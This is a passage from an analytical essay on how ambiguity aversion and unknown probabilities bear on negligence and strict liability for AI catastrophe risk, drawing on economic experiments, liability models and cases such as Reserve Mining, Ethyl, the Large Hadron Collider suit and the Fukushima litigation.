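How people respond to unknown probabilities is uncertain. Most studies have found that people's attitudes change when the same bets are described as losses instead of gains, but Voorhoeve and colleagues found hardly any change.

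A 10% chance of losing €20 is also very different from a 0.1% chance of dying. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, studied much less likely events and found that people gave them too much weight, and gave an unlikely event more weight by itself than as part of a larger event. If jurors do the same, a plaintiff who describes a nerve-agent attack, a failed power grid and a stolen virus separately could make AI seem more dangerous than one who describes them together as "misuse." This difference is hard to defend as a preference, because the danger is the same either way.

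*Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024) found that many people like a little ambiguity but dislike a lot. In Franzoni's formula, however, an ambiguity-averse victim will pay something to remove even a small spread in the probabilities. Given the 2024 results, some people might not mind a toxicologist's range of 10% to 20% but strongly dislike a gap like the one between 0.12% and 20% for AI. That would give courts a reason to count ambiguity only when it is severe.

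### Fear of blame

People may avoid unknown odds because they worry about looking foolish. If someone loses a bet with a known 50% chance of winning, observers call it bad luck, but if the odds were unknown, they may call it bad judgment. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008), in *Causes of ambiguity aversion*, tested this by ensuring that no one else could tell whether a participant had lost.

The main experiment used two DVDs as prizes, *About a Boy* and *Catch Me if You Can*. Most students in an earlier survey had strongly preferred one or the other, but an observer couldn't guess which. Each of the 140 participants, all students in the Netherlands, was certain to win one of the two. They assigned an X to one film and an O to the other, drew a card from one of two stacks, and rolled a die to select one of the six symbols on the card. Each card in the known stack had three Xs and three Os,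 while those in the unknown stack could have any mix of the two.

Half of the students first told the experimenter which film they wanted, and the others kept it secret. When the stacks cost the same, 65% of those who had told the experimenter picked the known stack, but only 33% of the others did. When the unknown stack was 50 cents cheaper, the figures were 43% and 17%. Secrecy therefore removed the aversion and led most students to prefer the unknown odds.

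A smaller experiment with 41 students had a similar result. In a hypothetical bet, 79% of those who had to give their names and might have to explain themselves chose the known odds, compared with 50% of those who stayed anonymous.

Secrecy may also have let some students decide which film they wanted after seeing which one they got. Of the 40 who kept their preference secret, chose the unknown stack and had a favorite film, 26 said afterward that they had won it, more than chance would predict.

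If fear of blame is the main cause of ambiguity aversion, the case for counting ambiguity in negligence law is weaker. The railway's neighbors didn't choose to live with unknown odds of a fire, so nobody could blame them for choosing badly, and they wouldn't need a premium to make up for possible blame. But officials make decisions in public and have good reason to fear blame. An agency that avoided ambiguity for this reason would be protecting its own reputation, and might harm the public by doing so.

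Fear of blame probably doesn't fully explain ambiguity aversion. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared people with different levels of sophistication and found the aversion at every level. A dislike of complicated problems explained part of it, but only among less sophisticated participants. For everyone, the main cause was treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones. This fits Ellsberg's report that experts kept their choices after reflection, and it counts against the view that the aversion is just confusion.

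### Jurors and conflicting experts

The economist Kip Viscusi has found stronger aversion than Binmore and colleagues did. In studies published in 1992 and 1997, Viscusi asked people directly what known probability they would consider equivalent to an uncertain one, while Binmore and colleagues inferred it from a series of choices. This difference in method may explain some of the difference in results. Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, in *Preference Reversals for Ambiguity Aversion*, found that a person's apparent attitude to ambiguity can reverse when researchers measure it differently. A court that wanted a figure for θ would therefore have to choose a method as well as a sample.

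Viscusi's 1997 paper, *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, found that people who received conflicting estimates of a danger gave more weight to the higher one. Jurors who did this with the two camps' estimates of 0.12% and 20% would put the risk above the simple average of about 10%.

Viscusi's word "alarmist" suggests a bias. Supporters of ambiguity aversion could call the same behavior caution, but the two interpretations have different consequences in court. Jurors who believe the higher estimate because it is higher have made a mistake about P, and a judge could try to correct it. If jurors instead have no view about which expert is right but dislike the disagreement, they may be expressing the kind of preference that Franzoni would count. A verdict doesn't show which of these happened, and if both did, the same ambiguity would count against the defendant twice.

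Jaeger's experiments can't separate the two, because they gave every participant a definite value for P. They do suggest that the choice of expert will matter a great deal, because P influenced judgments of negligence more than B or L did, possibly without participants noticing. P and L had extra influence for both property damage and injuries, for both individuals and companies, and whether the danger fell on one known person or on many unidentified people. When experts disagree about P, jurors therefore have to rely on the least reliable evidence for the number that affects them most.

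### Liability and insurance

In *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, Pannequin and Ropaul used a task slightly more like running a business that could injure someone than drawing chips from a bag. Their 122 participants, tested near Paris in 2015, played producers who might cause an accident and lose up to 10,000 units of money, worth €10. The chance of an accident was either a known 10% or an unknown value of 0%, 10% or 20%. Participants could spend up to 1,000 units to reduce the damage from an accident, and spending 400 minimized their total expected cost.

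When participants had to pay for all the damage and could not buy insurance, they spent more than 400 in 51% of decisions if they knew the probability and in 69% if they didn't. When they could buy insurance, the figures were 28% and 29%.

In a separate set of lottery choices, only 8% of these people had been ambiguity averse, while 49% were neutral and 43% liked ambiguity. Pannequin and Ropaul's theory predicted that people who liked ambiguity would spend too little on care, but without insurance most of their decisions under ambiguity were at or above 400. The lotteries therefore predicted poorly how people behaved once they could be liable for harm. Those who call ambiguity aversion a bias can argue that no stable attitude connects the two tasks. Their opponents can answer that lotteries don't measure a caution that appears only when people might cause harm.

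Experience doesn't seem to remove the aversion. Trautmann and colleagues cite research that found it among business owners and managers who were used to making decisions under uncertainty. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers for *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), and all three groups wanted to charge higher premiums when the risk was ambiguous.

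But insurers have reasons other than ambiguity aversion to charge more when probabilities are unknown. Kunreuther and colleagues found that concern about insolvency also influenced premiums. An insurer that prices 1,000 policies using the same underestimate of risk will lose money on them as a group, as in Al-Najjar's example of repeated draws from an unknown urn. Even an insurer that was neutral about ambiguity would want to charge more for that risk. High premiums are therefore weak evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity, and they aren't clear evidence of bias either.

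Some insurers have tried to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 the data company Verisk introduced optional standard wording that lets American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

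Excluding a risk is a stronger response than charging a higher premium, since an insurer with a single probability for each loss should be willing to name a price. Correlated losses could also explain exclusions, because a flaw in one widely used AI model might produce thousands of claims at once. Whatever the reason, exclusions weaken one of Franzoni's arguments for strict liability, which is that a large company can usually find insurance more easily than its victims can. They also leave courts without a market premium they could use to estimate the cost of ambiguity about AI.

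## How ambiguity changes the care that potential injurers take

A developer that cannot insure against an AI disaster may have to pay for one itself, so the threat of liability should affect how careful it is. Economists have studied how this incentive changes when a company doesn't know how likely an accident is. In their models, the company chooses the precautions, and its attitude to ambiguity matters more than anyone else's.

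### When the probability is known

In the standard model, a company knows the probability of an accident, and only its own care affects the harm. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, explain why negligence and strict liability then produce the same care. Care is efficient when it minimizes the sum of its own cost and the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company pays both, so it minimizes its own costs by taking efficient care. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care at the efficient level, and the company pays for harm only if it falls short. It therefore has no reason to exceed the standard, but it is better off meeting it than falling short and paying for all the harm.

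Suppose a railway has a 20% chance of starting a fire each year. It can't change that chance, but it can limit the damage by clearing a strip of brush beside the track.

| Strip | Yearly cost | Damage from a fire | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Narrow | $4,000 | $100,000 | $24,000 |
| Medium | $12,000 | $50,000 | $22,000 |
| Wide | $27,000 | $20,000 | $31,000 |

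The medium strip is efficient. Under strict liability, the railway pays the total cost, so it chooses the strip with the lowest total. Under negligence, the medium strip costs the railway $12,000 and frees it from liability, while the cheapest way to break the rule costs $24,000.

English and American courts mostly use negligence, which is odd if the two rules work equally well, because negligence costs more to run. A court has to set a standard of care and decide whether the defendant met it. Researchers have looked for an explanation in what the standard model leaves out, including ambiguity.

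### Teitelbaum's model

Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, gave the company a neo-additive belief, which is a best guess at the probability that the company only partly trusts. A company with such a belief gives an option f the value

V(f) = (1 − δ) × E_π[ u(f) ] + δ × [ α × worst(f) + (1 − α) × best(f) ].

- π is the best-guess probability, and E_π[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if that guess is right.
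- δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures ambiguity. The company's confidence in its guess is 1 − δ.
- worst(f) and best(f) are the utilities of the option's worst and best outcomes, and α is the weight on the worst.

With δ at 0 this is ordinary expected utility, and with δ at 1 it is Hurwicz's rule.

For the railway, the worst outcome is a fire and the best is a year without one. Let x be the yearly cost of the strip and D(x) the damage a fire would still do. Under strict liability, the railway minimizes

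x + [ (1 − δ)π + δα ] × D(x).

The expression in square brackets replaces the probability of a fire. It is greater than π if α is greater than π, which makes the railway pessimistic, and smaller if α is smaller, which makes the railway optimistic.

Suppose π is 20% and δ is 0.5. An optimistic railway (α = 0) acts as if the chance of a fire were 10%, and a pessimistic one (α = 1) acts as if it were 60%. The table shows the total cost of each strip as each railway sees it.

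| Strip | Optimistic railway | Pessimistic railway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Narrow | $14,000 | $64,000 |
| Medium | $17,000 | $42,000 |
| Wide | $29,000 | $39,000 |

The railway clears too little if it is optimistic and too much if it is pessimistic. Teitelbaum finds more generally that ambiguity usually makes optimistic injurers less careful and pessimistic ones more careful, and that neither liability rule is always efficient.

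When an accident is unlikely, a company needs very little pessimism to be on the cautious side of this line. If the best guess of the accident's probability is 1%, a company with an α of 0.05 already counts as pessimistic. Only a company that almost ignores the worst case would do too little to limit the damage from a rare disaster.

### Why negligence is less sensitive

If the court requires the medium strip, both railways will clear it. The pessimistic railway gains nothing from the wide strip, because the medium one already protects it from liability. The optimistic railway complies because it puts the cost of complying at $12,000 and the cost of the cheapest violation at $14,000. A company's liability jumps from nothing to the whole loss when it falls below the standard, so it can misjudge the probability quite badly and still prefer to comply. Teitelbaum suggests that negligence may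 therefore be the better rule.

Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, calculated how much ambiguity would make an injurer ignore the standard. In their example, an injurer with an α of 0 and a best guess of 25% still complies unless δ is above 0.94. They conclude that violations of this kind are unlikely to matter in practice. But the threshold depends on the cost of compliance. It is only 0.6 for the railway, and would be lower if the medium strip were more expensive. Chakravarty and Kelsey also acknowledge that the advantage of negligence depends on neo-additive beliefs and does not carry over to the smooth model.

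### Precautions that change the odds

Clearing brush limits the damage from a fire, whereas spark arresters make a fire less likely. The difference matters because P in the Hand formula is a reduction in probability. Mondello (2013), in *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, sets out a version of Teitelbaum's model in which care reduces the probability of an accident and the loss L stays the same. Under strict liability, the company then minimizes

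x + [ (1 − δ)π(x) + δα ] × L.

Care affects only π(x), which gets only part of the company's weight, so ambiguity reduces care whatever α is. Even a pessimistic company, which worries a lot about the worst case, takes less care because it thinks the worst could happen however careful it is. In Pandya's original example, spark arresters cost $35,000 and prevented $40,000 of expected damage. A railway with a δ of 0.5 would value them at $20,000 and would not install them.

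Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that care mainly limits damage, because they doubt that someone who doesn't know the probability of an accident can know how care would change it. That doubt is reasonable for AI, but a developer must still decide whether to pay for safeguards meant to prevent a disaster.

Two experiments fit this distinction. In Pannequin and Ropaul's (2015) experiment, participants could pay to reduce the damage from an accident, and those without insurance spent more when the probability was unknown. In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016), participants could pay to make a disaster less likely, and they invested less under ambiguity. Their optimism did not explain their choices. This also fits Mondello's version, in which α affects only a cost that care cannot change. But the experiments differed in other ways, and Lampach and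 colleagues found strong evidence that concerns about fairness influenced the choices.

### Victims' care and hidden choices

Victims can often protect themselves too. The railway's neighbors might keep their haystacks away from the track, but under strict liability they have no reason to, since the railway will pay for any loss. Chakravarty and Kelsey find that a negligence rule usually works better in such cases. If the railway meets its standard of care, the neighbors bear the loss, and ambiguity-averse neighbors will take even more care than is efficient. But if the railway is optimistic enough to ignore the standard, the result is the worst combination, because neighbors who expect compensation will take no care either.

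Courts also can't observe everything a company does. Chakravarty and Kelsey's example is the quality of the cement in an oil well like the one in BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the standard on everything the court can check has no reason to be careful about the rest. Splitting the loss doesn't solve this, because if the company and the victims each bear half, each gets only half the benefit of preventing it.

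Chakravarty and Kelsey show that a court could use ambiguity aversion to give both sides the full incentive. Their rule combines negligence with punitive damages:

1. A company that falls below the standard of care pays for the loss.
2. If the company meets the standard and the loss is below a set threshold, the victims bear it.
3. If the loss is above the threshold, the company pays for it and also pays the victims punitive damages, even if it met the standard.

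The court sets the threshold so high that a loss can exceed it only if both sides have taken too many hidden risks. An ambiguity-averse company gives extra weight to its worst case, paying punitive damages, so it limits those risks. The victims' worst case is a large loss with no compensation, so they are careful too, and each side acts as though it would bear the whole loss.

The right amount of punitive damages depends on how ambiguity averse the company is, and too large an amount might put it out of business. Chakravarty and Kelsey reply that courts already put a value on subjective losses, such as the loss of a limb, and that even too small an award would be an improvement. In practice, courts may not be free to choose the amount. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a jury awarded about $5 billion in punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court limited them to about $500 million.

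The threshold would be harder to apply to AI. In the model, an extremely large loss proves that both sides behaved badly. An AI disaster could be enormous even if the developer had been careful, and the rule would then punish the developer for bad luck. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has separately proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability for AI.

### Losses of unknown or enormous size

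A company may also be unsure how much damage an accident would do. Mondello gives the example of a leak into groundwater that might cost €500,000 or €3 million to deal with. Suppose regulators put the average cost at €1 million, and the company's δ is 0.5. The company would treat the cost as €750,000 if its α were 0, and as €2 million if its α were 1, so it would take too little care in the first case and too much in the second.

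Mondello concludes that the company would choose the same inefficient level of care under negligence as under strict liability. This is hard to accept when that level is too high, because under negligence as courts usually apply it, a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm, so even a very pessimistic one has no reason to exceed the standard. Mondello also finds that neither rule is clearly better if the judge and the regulator disagree about the ideal level of care, since the result then depends on how optimistic the company is.

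Langlais (2010), in *Safety and the Allocation of Costs in Large Accidents*, considers disasters too large for society to insure fully. People in the model act as if an accident were more likely than it is, even when they know the true probability. Negligence and strict liability both generally fail to produce the best result. Sharing such a loss efficiently would require payments even in years without an accident, but a liability rule requires them only after one. Negligence has the further problem that efficient care may be so expensive that companies prefer to break the rule.

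An example from Ramakrishnan shows how this could happen with AI. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster. It can choose among three safety programs. Without any of them, the chance of the disaster is 2%.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
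| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so under strict liability it chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan expects a negligence rule to give the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programs, because taking enough care would free it from liability.

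On these numbers, this is true of the advanced program, which costs $50 million if it frees the developer from liability, while the basic program and the risk of bankruptcy together cost $60 million. It isn't true of the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million. If a court required the comprehensive program, which is the efficient standard, a developer that considered only these costs would choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. The court would therefore get less care than if it had required only the advanced program. Concern for its reputation might lead the developer to take more care, but its limited assets have much the same effect as optimism, even if it knows the odds exactly.

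### Harms that nobody foresaw

Chakravarty and colleagues also study what they call unawareness, where people don't know that an activity is possible, that a kind of harm exists, or that a familiar activity can cause a familiar harm. The paper's examples include fracking, mad cow disease, and the link between American football and a degenerative brain disease. When people in the model discover a new possibility, they assign it some probability and keep the relative odds of the events they already knew about. For example, if they thought one of those events was twice as likely as another, they still do.

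Chakravarty and colleagues argue that negligence spreads knowledge of new dangers better than strict liability. Suppose nobody knew that trains could start fires until a court required a railway to clear the medium strip. Other railways could work out that the yearly chance of a fire must be between 16% and 50%, because the medium strip is the cheapest choice only in that range. In the paper's model, care can vary by any amount, so companies can work out the exact probability from the standard and use it to find their own best level of care, even if their costs differ. From a verdict under strict liability, they would learn only that a train had caused a fire.

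This argument assumes that the court learns the probability from the lawsuit, either because the parties have good reason to investigate it or because there are many suits. A single accident shows that a harm is possible but is little evidence of how often it will happen. Several of the paper's examples ended without a court setting any standard. Manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange settled with Vietnam veterans for $180 million, and the National Football League settled with former players for about $1 billion. Even when a case reaches a verdict, jurors usually decide only whether the defendant was careless, without saying how much care would have been enough.

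A lawsuit over an unforeseen AI failure could still alert other developers to it. The first victim might lose because nobody could have foreseen the harm, but the lawsuit would make the danger foreseeable in later victims' cases.

### When the court's estimate is no better

Negligence leads the optimistic railway to clear the wide strip because the court in the example knows that the chance of a fire is 20%. If the court wrongly believed that it was 10%, it would require only the narrow strip. Every railway would then clear just the narrow strip, including the pessimistic one, which would have cleared the wide strip under strict liability.

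If the court wrongly believed that the chance was 60%, it would require the wide strip. The pessimistic railway would comply. But a railway that knew the true figure would find it cheaper to clear the medium strip and pay for any fires, and the optimistic one would clear the narrow strip. Each would clear the same strip as under strict liability, so the standard would not correct the pessimistic railway or the optimistic one.

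One reason to trust the court's figure, according to Chakravarty and Kelsey, is that the court may have records of many similar accidents, while the company may never have had one. But they add that there is a case for a model in which the court faces ambiguity too. Langlais objects more strongly that Teitelbaum and others define efficient care as if the planner had none of the difficulty that everyone else has in judging the probability.

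For the most advanced AI, there are no records of catastrophes to give the court an advantage. If the only estimates of the chance of a fire were 0.12% and 20%, like those of the two groups in the 2023 project, the court couldn't tell whether to require the medium strip or none. Developers also know much more about their systems than courts do. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find independent experts, because many outside specialists used to work for the leading companies, may still own shares in them, and need the companies' permission to test their models.

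The court has the advantages of earning nothing from releasing a model and hearing from experts on both sides. It may also recognize that a developer has ignored its own test results, but that would be evidence of a particular mistake and would not give the court a reliable probability.

Franzoni considers a company and a victim who disagree about the probability of harm, where both estimates fit the evidence and it may be impossible to say which is better. Under strict liability, the company's estimate determines how much care it takes. Under negligence, Franzoni would base the standard of care on the victim's estimate, because the victim will bear the loss if the company meets that standard.

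When the company is more optimistic than its potential victims, Franzoni prefers strict liability with damages above the full loss, whereas Teitelbaum's results favor negligence. If the railway thinks the chance of a fire is 10% and its neighbors think it is 20%, doubling the damages would lead the railway to clear the medium strip, and the neighbors would receive more than they lost if a fire occurred. The recommendations differ because Teitelbaum treats the company's optimism as a departure from a correct estimate, while Franzoni does not assume that anyone knows the correct estimate.

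### Reasons not to investigate

A court's estimate of the danger from an AI model will depend heavily on what its developer has found out. Teitelbaum's model treats the amount of ambiguity as fixed, but a developer can reduce it by testing the AI, or leave it high by not testing.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability can discourage AI developers from testing their models. Test records may help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm, or that the developer knew about the danger, which could expose the developer to punitive damages. They can also be evidence of reasonable care, so testing is sometimes worth the legal risk. Makers of cars and chemicals have a similar reason to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to report dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks AI lacks a comparable system, but notes that recent state laws require developers of the most advanced models to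 adopt safety protocols.

Strict liability could make the problem worse. A developer that has to pay for any harm traced to its model has more reason to make tracing difficult. For example, it could publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone could run a copy. If a criminal then used a copy in a cyberattack, the victims might be unable to prove which model it was. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log how people use it. A negligence rule creates the same temptation, but a jury might find that publishing the weights was careless.

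Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harm, or that did not hire independent investigators. They could also penalize a developer for leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used. A court could apply these penalties without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But a plaintiff would first have to win the underlying lawsuit, so a developer could escape the penalty for not investigating if the plaintiff could not prove a breach without the evidence an investigation would have produced.

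## What courts and regulators have done with unquantified risks

Courts and regulators have often had to decide what to do about a danger when nobody could reliably estimate its probability. American judges faced this problem in the 1970s, when the federal government, three states and several environmental groups tried to stop a mining company from dumping waste into Lake Superior.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

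The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and put about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The waste contained fibers that experts could not meaningfully distinguish from asbestos, and the plant also released them into the air. In April 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it. The company appealed, and the Eighth Circuit decided the case in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

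Asbestos workers who breathed heavy dust had died of cancer three to four times as often as expected, but nobody knew how much fiber the people of Silver Bay were breathing or what amount was safe. The evidence about water was weaker, because no study had shown that swallowing the fibers was harmful. An expert for the plaintiffs calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. The company's expert calculated that residents would have to drink far more contaminated water for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. A study of tissue from dead Duluth residents found almost no fibers that could have come from the plant.

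The trial judge had also appointed a neutral expert, Dr. Arnold Brown, who testified that as a scientist he could not predict that the fibers would cause cancer, but that as a physician he wanted them out of the water.

The appeal judges similarly held that the company was "endangering" health under federal water pollution law, although they found that harm was not "more likely than not" and that the probability of harm from the water was low. They reasoned that a reasonable medical theory supported the fear and that the consequences would be serious if the theory was right. The company had to stop discharging waste into the water, but the judges gave it time to move disposal onto land, for which it had offered to spend $243 million. It also had to bring the fibers in Silver Bay's air below a medically significant level. The judges suggested using the level in an ordinary city such as St.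 Paul, a target they could set without knowing the probability of harm.

This is close to Sunstein's view that strong precautions are reasonable when the probability is unknown, the harm is grave and the cost is bearable. The judges rejected immediate closure, the most cautious option, partly because the workers' union pointed out that long unemployment also damages health, and thought this harm might be more certain than any harm from the water.

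The judges also contrasted "unpredictable health effects" with the "clearly predictable" economic consequences of closing the plant. They treated the unpredictability as a reason to wait, although an ambiguity-averse court would have seen it as a reason to close the plant.

According to EBSCO, studies that began in 1973 failed to confirm that the water was a serious threat. That doesn't make the order a mistake, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake if the house never burns down.

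### Lead in gasoline

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food and old paint, so nobody could say how much harm leaded gasoline did.

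In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), lead manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency, but the full court then upheld the agency's rule by five votes to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so no fixed probability defines it. "[A] lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. The probability needed to justify regulation is therefore "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided." Break-even probabilities are also inversely proportional to the harm.

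*Ethyl* is therefore closest to the argument for using a single best estimate, although the judges did not require a number. They left the burden of precautions out of their definition of danger, so they compared the probability of harm times its severity (P times L) with an unstated level of significance. They let the EPA draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, but not from "hunches or wild guesses," a limit that guards against what Phillips-Robins calls fanaticism.

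*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* lends less independent support to *Reserve Mining* than it seems to. Judge Wright had dissented when a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the EPA in *Ethyl*, and the Eighth Circuit borrowed from that dissent in *Reserve Mining*. A year later, Wright's opinion for the full D.C. Circuit cited *Reserve Mining* as support for the same reasoning. Congress endorsed the precautionary approach in 1977 by changing the Clean Air Act standard to emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

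The manufacturers also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. The court answered with an example in which the air adds 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood, and food adds another 30. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. Wright compared the manufacturers' test to measuring the extra effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill someone swallows.

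To prove P, the probability of harm, a negligence plaintiff has to show something close to one developer's product being dangerous by itself. An agency with a statute like the Clean Air Act could regulate AI developers whose products were dangerous only in combination. The judges who reviewed the EPA's decision also asked only whether it had a rational basis, an advantage the plaintiff would not have.

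### The collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They alleged that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a tiny black hole or starting one of two other reactions. The US government answered with a safety review by CERN, the European organization that built the collider, which found "no basis for any concerns."

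In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the risk. She found that CERN's collider was not a "major Federal action," the only kind for which American law requires an environmental impact statement. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but thought it belonged in politics.

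In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on different grounds. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury or a "credible threat of harm," and the judges held that Wagner had offered only "speculative fear." They added that the US government had not caused the danger and could not remove it, because CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court.

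The Ninth Circuit's decision resembles a finding that the danger was unproved, and it had the same practical effect as setting the probability of disaster at zero. To calculate the expected loss, the court would have had to consider very small probabilities. If the collider's research was worth its construction cost and human extinction would cost $600 trillion (Posner's figure), stopping the collider would have been worthwhile at any probability of extinction above about one in 100,000. The court did not consider whether the probability exceeded that threshold.

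The credibility test serves the same purpose as Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be "realistic," and it has the same weakness, because the judges set no threshold for credibility. But the two lawsuits from the 1970s suggest what can make a fear credible. Asbestos and lead were known to hurt people at high doses, and in *Reserve Mining* a neutral expert considered the plaintiffs' theory reasonable. Wagner could not point to a comparable record of harm, and the official review contradicted him.

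### Fukushima

Unlike these cases, a lawsuit over the Fukushima nuclear disaster decided whether anyone had been careless. Its outcome depended on how much care company executives owed after they received a contested estimate of a rare event.

In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's Pacific coast. It estimated about a 20% chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. Historical records showed no such earthquake off Fukushima, and the headquarters later graded the reliability of this probability as C on a scale from A to D.

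In 2008 a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used the assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The ground around the reactors that later melted down was about 10 meters above sea level. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to study the calculation method and did not start building defenses. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site.

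TEPCO's shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf. According to Fortune (2022), the executives argued that the 2002 assessment was unreliable and that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, then roughly $95 billion. The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it. The court reached a similar conclusion about the 2008 calculation. It reasoned that because a nuclear accident could cause the nation's collapse, a plant's operator had to prevent one even if the possibility was remote.

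The judges first asked whether an estimate was credible enough to consider. Once they had admitted it, they expected the executives to act on it even though other experts doubted it. This approach resembles maxmin expected utility.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on June 6, 2025. Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino agreed that TEPCO should have respected the assessment. But the court held that the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025) and that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). It cancelled the whole award and rejected the shareholders' enlarged claim for 23.4 trillion yen, according to the official text published by the Courts of Japan. The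 shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

The High Court came close to treating the danger as unproved. The Hand formula would have required less proof. If adequate defenses would have cost 50 billion yen and prevented a loss of 13.3 trillion, the break-even probability was about 0.4%, roughly one-fiftieth of the 20% in the assessment. That 20% covered the whole trench, so the probability of a tsunami that would flood this plant was lower, and the defenses might have failed. But a court using the formula would have had to decide whether these doubts justified a fiftyfold reduction. Asking whether the data were "pressing" does not settle that question, because a danger can be worth guarding against even if it is unlikely to arrive soon.

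The executives' criminal trial ended differently from the 2022 civil case. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them in 2019, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* reports that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto on March 5, 2025. The third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died by then.

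The prosecution had argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until it was safe. A shutdown is a much heavier burden than waterproofing a building, so the criminal courts had reason to demand stronger evidence of danger before requiring one. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's decision, Maeda (2025) considers the acquittals consistent with earlier Japanese negligence law, in which courts weigh the duty to foresee harm together with the duty to avoid it. Because criminal cases have a higher standard of proof, the acquittals are also weak evidence that the executives took enough care.

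Other courts avoided the dispute about the assessment by deciding cases on causation. Evacuees had sued the Japanese government for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The Tokyo High Court held in *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024) that the government was not liable, whether or not the assessment had made a tsunami foreseeable, because the court could not find that regulation would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court had taken the same approach in 2022, reasoning that the real tsunami was so much larger than the predicted one that a seawall built for the prediction would probably have failed.

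That reasoning can settle who caused a loss, but it doesn't show that building the wall would have been a waste. A wall that would have failed in 2011 could still have been worth building in 2008, because P measures the benefit expected from a precaution before the event, across all the tsunamis that might come.

A later ruling, on September 2, 2026, concerned TEPCO rather than its executives. Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that 221 evacuees had asked the Osaka District Court for 2.9 billion yen from TEPCO and the government. The court awarded some of them a total of about 90 million yen from TEPCO and nothing from the government, again because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable for the damage they cause, so evacuees can win compensation from TEPCO without proving what its executives should have believed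 about tsunamis.

### When reasons run out

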